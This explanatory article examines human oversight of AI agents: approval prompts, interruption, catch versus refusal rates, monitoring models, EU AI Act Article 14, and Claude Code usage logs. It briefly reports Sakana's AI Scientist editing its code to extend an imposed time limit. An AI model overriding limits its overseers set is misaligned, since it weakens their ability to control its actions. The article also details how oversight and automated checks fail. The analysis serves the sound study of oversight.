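# Supervised AI agents: the ability to intervene and actual intervention

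## What it means to be able to intervene, and to intervene usefully

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other software as well as producing text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Typically, a large language model reads the user's request and makes a plan, and connected programs (a browser, a command line, an email account) carry it out. The user names a result and the agent chooses the steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes this as delegating discretion along with the task.

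That discretion makes mistakes more harmful. A chatbot's error is usually just a wrong sentence on a screen, but in live software the same error may delete a file, expose a secret or send money to the wrong place, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore give users ways to supervise the work. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automated process and steps in when needed. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it at any time. Passi and Singh quote the announcement as a clear example of the widespread belief that a person with these controls will prevent harm.

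The belief treats an opportunity, an act and a result as the same thing. An *opportunity to intervene* is a moment when a person could stop, change or refuse what an agent does, whether or not they do so. An *intervention* is the person's actual refusal, interruption, correction or takeover. An *error catch* is an intervention that stops or repairs a real error before it causes harm. A person can have hundreds of opportunities in a day, intervene a dozen times and catch no errors.

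### Five points of control

The first control usually applies before the agent has done anything. In *plan review*, the agent writes out the steps it intends to take and the user accepts, edits or rejects them. Corrections take little effort at this point, but Passi and Singh observe that agents revise their plans as they run into errors and gaps, so the agent may not do what the user approved.

An *approval prompt* is a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, showed these prompts by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tire of them can turn on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets actions run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the company's main subscription plans have,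 since 14 August 2026, started in a mode in which a classifier, a separate automated check, screens each action in the user's place. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

*Interruption* means stopping the agent during a *turn*, the work it does between a user message and its next stop. Unlike a prompt, which requires an answer, interruption depends on the user already watching and choosing to act. *Takeover* means the person performs steps in the agent's place, such as finishing a form in the browser.

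The last control is review of the finished work. *Pushback* is a correction, rejection or failure report that the user sends after the agent has finished a turn. It can get a faulty spreadsheet fixed before anyone relies on it. Pushback after a payment is still an intervention, but it comes too late to count as a catch because it cannot recall the money.

### From a control to a catch

A person can use any of these controls to catch an error only if the error becomes visible, the person looks, recognises it and acts in time, and the agent obeys.

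Errors are visible less often than a screen full of activity suggests. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted tolerance and the output looked correct. The team found the shortcut only when it went back through the agent's procedure. This was a *silent defect*, an error that the checks shown to the user do not reveal, and a stop button would not have helped someone who saw only the output. Timing can also hide an error. Chen and colleagues note that a tool's state sometimes becomes visible only after the agent has called it,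 when the user has already answered the prompt.

Even when the evidence is on the screen, reading it takes effort. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked it to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and a user auditing them would have had to read 7,230 words. Approval prompts break the work into smaller pieces, but a click on "approve" is poor evidence that anyone has read the piece. Anthropic's engineers describe approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

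Recognizing a mistake takes knowledge of the task. The same laboratory had to guard against a mismatch between two programming languages, Python, which numbers list items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. An agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the plot looks plausible, so a user could study it closely and still approve it.

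A person may also have too little time to intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the extreme case of an override that is available for only a split second, so that the person cannot press the button even if they know they should. They also describe "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. An agent can make a working limit similarly ineffective. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This is a reason to treat an agent's compliance as a step that can fail, although the researchers had imposed the limit in advance and the system was not disobeying a live command.

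The steps combine by multiplication. If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, then for a single control

P(catch) = P(visible) × P(looks) × P(recognises) × P(acts in time) × P(agent obeys).

Suppose, for illustration, that every step succeeds 90% of the time. The person then catches about 59% of errors. If the person looks at only half of the visible errors and nothing else changes, the figure drops to about 33%, and a stop button that never failed would raise it only to 36%. A later control may still catch an error that gets past an earlier one, but it adds little if it relies on the same uninformative display.

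### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues, a group drawn from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of the person in charge. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
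- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

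Causal power corresponds to the last two steps between control and catch, and epistemic access corresponds to visibility and recognition. Self-control affects whether the person looks at all. Intentions affect several steps without corresponding to any one of them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both watch an automated system for unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the system ranks lower, the two duties conflict. Accountability can also backfire. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify the override.

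On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If a user could not have known what an agent was doing, clicking "approve" does not make them morally responsible for the result, regardless of any contract. Passi and Singh make a related complaint, borrowing the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

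The definition has a weakness as a test of a real product, which Sterz and colleagues partly concede. It relies heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. It also risks circularity. After a missed error, an investigator can nearly always conclude that the person lacked epistemic access, so the four conditions are better at sorting the causes of a failure than at predicting how often failures will occur. They have nonetheless become a common reference point. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues adopt all four in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends them with principles of work design, on the reasoning that an interface cannot remove bad intentions but a motivating job may encourage good ones.

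Passi and Singh divide oversight differently, into knowledge, observation, control and intervention, and argue that intervention depends heavily on the other three. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Anthropic's study of autonomy holds that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approval of every action. This is closer to Passi and Singh's view than it may seem, because Anthropic also recommends that developers give users trustworthy visibility into what agents do, and Passi and Singh agree that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Whether users of current products are in a position to intervene when it matters is still disputed, and the answer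 depends on how many errors they catch.

### Catch rates and refusal rates

The *catch rate* is the share of errors that the person catches. A *false stop* is an intervention against an action that was fine, and the false-stop rate is the share of fine actions that the person stops. A false stop halts work, and the agent may then try something worse. The *base rate* is the share of all actions or outputs that are wrong or dangerous.

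For approval prompts, one identity ties these quantities to the figure that companies can most easily log, the share of prompts that users refuse:

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Here r is the refusal rate, p the base rate, s the catch rate and f the false-stop rate. The first term counts refusals of dangerous actions and the second counts refusals of harmless ones. A log of clicks provides only r, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

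In a hypothetical log of 10,000 prompts, users refuse 300 and approve the rest. Their 97% approval rate matches the one Anthropic has logged among Claude Code users. Of the 10,000 actions, 20 are dangerous. That number is invented, and the true number in a real log is usually unknown. The table compares a user who catches 3 of the 20 with one who catches them all.

| | Catches 3 of 20 | Catches 20 of 20 |
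|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 3 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 17 | 0 |
| Harmless actions refused | 297 | 280 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 15% | 100% |
| False-stop rate | 2.98% | 2.81% |

Nobody can tell these two users apart from the log alone. The first lets 17 dangerous actions through and the second lets none through, yet their false-stop rates differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Solving the identity for the catch rate gives s = (r − (1 − p)·f)/p, and dividing by a very small p magnifies any error in the false-stop rate f. With these numbers, an analyst who misjudged the false-stop rate by a tenth of a percentage point would misjudge the catch rate by about fifty percentage points. Examining the refusals wouldn't settle how good the second user is either, because 14 out of every 15 of even that user's refusals are false stops.

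Refusal rates are more informative when errors are common. If 10% of actions were wrong and users refused 3% of all actions, they could have caught at most 30% of the errors, even if every refusal was correct. The identity covers only actions that users are prompted to approve, so it leaves out dangerous actions that run under auto-approve. A catch rate for the whole system has to count those as misses unless someone catches them later.

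The direct solution is to know in advance which actions are dangerous, which experimenters can do by planting them. Anthropic did this in a study, and paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and AI safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the oversight provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under item (e), they must be able to intervene by using a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe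 state". Under item (d), they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output.

The other items concern the overseers themselves. Under (a) and (c), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Under (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces. The Act therefore requires more than a stop button. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider's duty is to enable awareness of the bias, and a person can be aware of it and still give in to it on the two-hundredth prompt. Sterz and colleagues find item (b) oddly specific, because the list omits exhaustion, low motivation and other biases that also weaken oversight. Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require providers to measure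 the catch rate.

Article 14 also covers general coding or browsing agents only when their intended use puts them in the high-risk class. According to a legal talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the Act does not oblige private end-users to oversee anything. The talk did not settle how to arrange oversight for more autonomous agents. Even a "safe state" can be hard to identify, and the seminar's group on automated driving asked whether one exists for a vehicle at all.

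As of December 2026, the article does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the five items in paragraph 4 of the text that Parliament approved in 2024.

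Technical standards were supposed to clarify what "effectively" means in practice, and their lateness was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management, while the rest are still in development. Langer and colleagues suggest that an evaluation could measure how often overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, and how the system performs with and without overseers.

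## Models of when a person should check and when they will

The best-known account of why supervision fails is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

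Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

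Taking over is also hard, partly because skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from their own clumsy handling. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation, at a time when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

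Bainbridge also called one version of the monitor's task "impossible". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But human judgement is a poor test of the computer if the designers chose to use a computer because human judgement was not good enough.

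For AI agents, the argument predicts that people will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and that those who have delegated longest will be worst at taking over, but it gives no estimate of the size of either effect. The half-hour limit applies to someone watching a display on which little happens, whereas many users of agents do something else while the agent works. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work or simulator practice, and the paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of published cases, found that the ironies persisted despite large improvements in reliability and speed, but it could not establish how widespread they were.

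### When an ideal reviewer objects

A reviewer who never tired would still let errors through. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from ambiguous evidence, shows why. A command that deletes a folder might be routine tidying or a disaster, and the reviewer has to judge from what is on the screen. The *likelihood ratio* of that evidence is how many times more probable it would be if the action were dangerous than if it were harmless. To keep expected costs as low as possible, the reviewer should object when the ratio exceeds

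β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false stop / cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Objecting pays when the probability of danger, given the evidence, times the cost of a miss is greater than the probability of harmlessness times the cost of a false stop. The odds of danger after seeing the evidence are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and rearranging gives β.

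The earlier hypothetical log had 20 dangerous actions in 10,000, a base rate p of 0.002, so (1 − p)/p is 499. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false stop, β is about 50, and the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least about 50 times as probable if the action is dangerous as if it is harmless. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, β is about 0.5, and the reviewer should object even when the evidence is up to about twice as probable if the action is harmless.

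How many errors a reviewer catches at these thresholds depends on how well the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The theory measures this ability by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from each kind of action. The table assumes a d′ of 2 and normally distributed evidence.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false stop | β | Dangerous actions caught, of 20 | Harmless actions refused, of 9,980 |
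|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.9 | 3.4 (17%) | 16 (0.16%) |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 18.2 (91%) | about 2,570 (26%) |

Both rows describe a reviewer with the same ability and the same attention, so a reviewer who catches only 17% of dangerous actions can still be acting ideally, given the cost ratio. Anthropic's paid testers had a similarly low catch rate, but that doesn't show they were ideal reviewers, because someone who approved nearly everything unread would also catch few dangerous actions. Better evidence helps more than stricter instructions. If a clearer display raised d′ from 2 to 3 at the ten-to-one cost ratio, the ideal reviewer would catch 58% of dangerous actions and still refuse only about 25 harmless ones.

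In laboratory tasks, people shift their threshold when the base rate changes, but by less than the formula requires. When errors are very rare, this should lead an attentive person to object more often than the ideal reviewer would. The formula assumes that the reviewer examines every action, so it does not account for inattention. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the base rate and both costs, which users of agents seldom do.

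### When a check is worth its cost

Reading a prompt takes time, so a person must decide whether to look before deciding whether to object. A simple rule is to check when

P(error) × P(catch, if the person checks) × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and reveals half of the errors it covers. If two actions in 1,000 are wrong, one check in 1,000 catches an error, so checking is worthwhile only if each catch saves more than 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. If one action in ten is wrong, one check in 20 catches an error, and each catch needs to save only more than five minutes. The same person could sensibly read every command that touches a customer database and skim the ones that edit a draft. A check has no value if it could not change the person's decision, however quick it is.

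People seem to make roughly this trade-off. In the interview study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant described becoming careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

People act on their own estimate of the error rate, and experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous, about two-thirds of users would see none in their first 200. With 95% confidence, 200 actions without a dangerous one rule out only error rates above about 1.5%, more than seven times the true rate. Some users will relax too much on this evidence, and those who are right to relax will have no way of knowing it.

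The rule also assumes that people decide whether to check, but some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* realised only afterwards that their oversight had slackened. The person who spends the 15 seconds checking may not be the one who bears the loss, so a user who counts only their own losses will check too little when an agent handles other people's data.

### Complacency or sensible neglect

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to investigators' habit of calling people complacent when they miss a machine's error. They argued that a missed fault proves complacency only if the person checked less often than an optimal monitor would have. Watching one display takes attention away from others, so someone who oversees reliable automation alongside other work should check it only occasionally, and will miss some faults however conscientious they are. Aerossurance's *Complacency*,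 an article on safety investigations, quotes their view that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

A small model shows how sparse optimal monitoring can be. Suppose each look costs c, faults arrive at rate λ, and every minute that a fault goes unnoticed costs h. A person who looks every T minutes pays c/T per minute for looking and, since a fault waits T/2 minutes on average, λhT/2 for late discovery. The total is lowest at

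T = √(2c/(λh)).

If a check takes half a minute, a fault occurs once in 1,000 minutes, and each unnoticed minute adds five minutes of repair work, the best interval between checks is about 14 minutes. If a fault occurred once in 4,000 minutes, the best interval would be about 28 minutes. An investigator who knew only that a fault had run for ten minutes might call the person monitoring negligent, even if that person had checked at the best interval.

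To tell the difference, the investigator needs to know when the person looked, how often faults occurred, what the person could have known about that, how quickly the harm grew and what other work was waiting. Incident reports rarely contain all of this. The answer also depends on the cost model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated optimal monitoring for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Unlike in the formula above, the best strategy there did not depend on the automation's reliability. Earlier participants whose automation was constantly reliable had monitored it at a higher cost than the others. That looks like complacency, except that their monitoring became more efficient over time.

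Moray and Inagaki's objection puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges complacency, but it leaves open whether people monitor optimally. Aerossurance also describes a 2012 proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors specialist, to drop the label "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. A user who does not know that an agent can delete files needs information, while one who knows and approves anyway may need a reason to care.

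### How many agents one person can serve

The cost of looking rises when one person runs several agents. Robotics researchers call the number of machines a person can usefully operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as

fan-out = (NT + IE)/IE

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and IE, the interaction effort, is treated here as the time it needs from the person. If a coding agent runs for 12 minutes unattended and then needs three minutes, one person can keep (12 + 3)/3 = 5 agents in rotation.

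In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate fan-out by dividing the time a robot stays active after each command by the interaction time. If agents stand idle while the user deals with them, an active time of 12 and an interaction time of 3 give a fan-out of 12/3 = 4, because one of the five agents is always with the user and the other four are working. A car has a fan-out of one because it rarely moves unless someone is steering it. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of set-up has a very high fan-out.

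In their simulated search tasks, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or stopped making progress. This consistently overestimated how long users would leave it alone. Users redirected robots early when they saw them heading into dead ends, or gave them shorter goals because they did not trust them. Early redirections can catch an error before it does harm, but a manager who plans staffing around the moments when agents stop and ask leaves no time for them. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the user must work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing.

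The basic formula also leaves out the delays that occur when several agents need attention at once. Suppose the 12-minute runs and three-minute consultations are averages, and both vary at random (exponentially distributed, in the standard queueing model). With five agents, each waits an average of 3.7 minutes for the user, and an average of 3.2 are working at any moment. With eight, the wait rises to 9.8 minutes and the number working rises only to 3.9. An agent paused at an approval prompt only loses time while it waits, but one running with an unnoticed error may continue to do damage.

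Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that models of drone control must include the time drones spend waiting for their operator. MIT course slides on the work distinguish the time a drone waits while the operator solves its problem, the time it waits while the operator deals with other drones, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. Better automation shortens the wait behind other drones, but operators still need time to grasp a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell found that this delay cut predicted capacity by 36%, even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptions.

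AI agents can also help manage the queue by choosing when to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person who can answer questions. One agent might need to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and another whether a shop's customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In each period, an agent can search existing records, continue with work that does not depend on the answer, or wait. It can also submit its question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. An agent that still has other work may do better to ask early, since the person can reply while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

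Wang and colleagues prove that no policy based only on each task's own state is always optimal, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their scheduling method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible on average, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents can identify what they are missing, so it cannot schedule attention for a mistake that no agent has detected.

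Fan-out has a related limitation, because it counts working agents but not the problems the person catches. If the user in the example cut each consultation from three minutes to 30 seconds by approving without reading, their calculated fan-out would rise from 5 to 25.

### Timing confirmations within a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Should Users Check?* at which steps a single agent should stop so the user can confirm its work. Most of the agents they reviewed ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. They watched eight people use three real agents on five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven disliked checking only at the end, and six said that even with the option of taking control during the run, they were unsure when to look.

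Participants mostly dealt with errors in the same order. They looked at the result (confirmation), went back through the steps to find the mistake (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the later steps (redo). The agent's list of actions often did not match the screen. In one travel task, the list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

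The model converts this sequence into expected time. Each step has some probability of being right, and once one step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong until someone fixes it. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i and will next look after step j. If every step takes the same time to check and redo, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error)·V(j) + Σ P(first error at m)·[D(m − i) + F + R(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

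where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain the fix and R the agent's time to redo one step. V is the shortest expected time remaining from a confirmed point. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the j that gives the lowest T. A longer gap saves confirmations but makes any error slower to find and repair.

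In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right. When some steps were more error-prone than others, the checks clustered around them. Checks were further apart when confirming took longer. They were also further apart when diagnosing errors or redoing steps was quicker, because errors found late then took less time to fix.

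Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in shopping (8 steps), image editing (12) and Overcooked (16), once with the scheduled intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions of each task had different content but the error in the same place. A seventh trial had no error, so that people would not always expect one. The order of tasks and methods varied between participants. The schedules were based on an assumed accuracy per step of 87.5%, 91% and 93% in the three settings, at which the agent would finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake.

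Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They saved 17.4% in shopping, 7.5% in image editing and 15.6% in Overcooked. Nearly all of the saving came from early errors, where the checks cut completion time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Participants spent more time on confirmation overall but 38% less on each confirmation, because they had only the most recent steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

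This is good evidence that well-timed checks save time with an unreliable agent. It is weaker evidence for the exact placement of the checks, because the only alternative participants tried was a single check at the end. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues' schedule was only slightly faster than random checks at the best frequency, so choosing roughly the right number of checks may matter more than choosing the right steps. The reported times also imply that seven trials took nearly half an hour, about twice the stated length of a session. Participants may therefore not have sat through all of the agent's working time, which is when real users' attention tends to drift.

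The test results do not include the share of errors that users caught, and the model assumes that a user who checks a wrong result always recognises it as wrong. In the preliminary study, the eight participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, although in two of those it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. The model also accounts only for time, so a mistaken payment counts as a few steps to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

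The participants also wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy. Many regarded filling a shopping cart as trivial, although the agent often failed at it and, according to the model, needed frequent checks.

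## What the logs of coding agents show

Most people who use an agent have no schedule of checks, so they decide when to look. Companies that run coding agents log approvals and interruptions, and some programmers publish whole sessions, so there is a large record of these decisions. The record is good evidence of how often people intervene but much weaker evidence of how often they catch errors, because an error that nobody noticed usually leaves no trace in it.

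### How Claude Code users change with experience

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

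Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may well explain part of the pattern, but it could explain all of it only if people interrupted far more often when auto-approving. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when auto-approving. This calculation assumes that those two rates stay fixed and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Anthropic does not report separate rates for the two.

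It does mention other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving by hand. The sample may also matter, because the users at the far end of the curve were unusually heavy users and may have supervised differently from the start. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared on 18 February had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends.

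Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step, such as testing, themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. The rest had less common reasons. The 32% probably includes most interruptions in which the user caught an error, but also those in which the user had forgotten to mention something.

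Short turns also limit the user's chance to interrupt. Half of all Claude Code turns ended within about 45 seconds, often too soon for the user to notice a problem. Users have more time to interrupt the longest turns, but need more patience to follow them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude rather than a person. Interventions may have fallen because the agent improved and needed fewer corrections, but they would also have fallen if staff had started paying less attention.

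For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic can see individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) but cannot link them into sessions. Claude classified 998,481 of these calls and labelled 73% as having a human in the loop in some way, which does not necessarily mean that the human could have stopped the action. The share was 87% for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these estimates as an upper bound. It checked a sample and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes wrong when it labelled a call as having some, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Some customers may also review the work later, which Anthropic cannot see.

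### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either figure, so the cause is hard to identify. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have become less careful, or the mix of users may have changed.

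These rates cover only the actions that produce a prompt. Claude Code reads and searches files without prompting the user, and users can write *allow-rules*, which exempt particular commands from approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell, the program through which the agent runs commands. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

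Many of the rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, since a Python program can run shell commands. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had exempted almost anything the agent might do; in the second, about half had.

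About 62% of users had at some point used "bypass" mode (a form of auto-approve) or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes much of what agents do, including the sessions where users had chosen to see no prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers, along with an experiment with planted commands and a comparison of flagged sessions, to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. It therefore had an interest in showing that people approve too readily. But OpenAI also found manual approval burdensome. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that until April 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, faced a similar choice between frequent approval requests and a "Full Access" mode that removed the requests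 but reduced oversight. OpenAI then added a second agent to approve or deny actions in the user's place.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but 3% of its prompts to approve a single action. Anthropic interprets this gap as a sign that people examine plans and approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

One is that a plan contains many decisions. If users objected to each decision in a plan as rarely as they refuse a prompt, 3% of the time, and did so independently, they would still object to something in 39% of plans with 16 decisions:

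1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

On these assumptions, the whole gap could arise without any difference in attention.

Users may also regard the plan as theirs to decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who rejects a plan may just be revising it, in which case the 39% would include many changes of preference and few errors.

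The last explanation is that plans are more convenient to review than prompts. A plan is written in ordinary language and tends to arrive while the user is at the keyboard thinking about the task. A prompt shows a command the user may not understand and may interrupt other work.

More detailed logs could help distinguish between these explanations. If reflex is the cause, refusals should become rarer as prompts accumulate within a session. If the number of decisions is the cause, users should reject long plans more often than short ones. Anthropic's August account doesn't break down real users' responses by point in the session or by plan length, although the testers in its experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as sessions went on.

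### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

Outside researchers have studied sessions that programmers chose to publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire. The sessions come from 589 people and over 700 public repositories (online folders that hold a project's code). In the current version, with data up to September 2026, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, so they did one or the other in about half of all turns.

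This high rate of pushback does not necessarily mean that the agents made errors that often, because pushback also includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field, which is a real error. Another told the agent to undo work and take a completely different approach, which may or may not indicate an error.

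The 46% pushback rate is based on labels from a language model, which agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If 21% of all its labels are wrong, the true rate could be as low as 25%, if every error is a prompt wrongly labelled as pushback, or as high as 67%, if every error is pushback that the model missed. The 46% is accurate only if the two kinds of error roughly cancel out.

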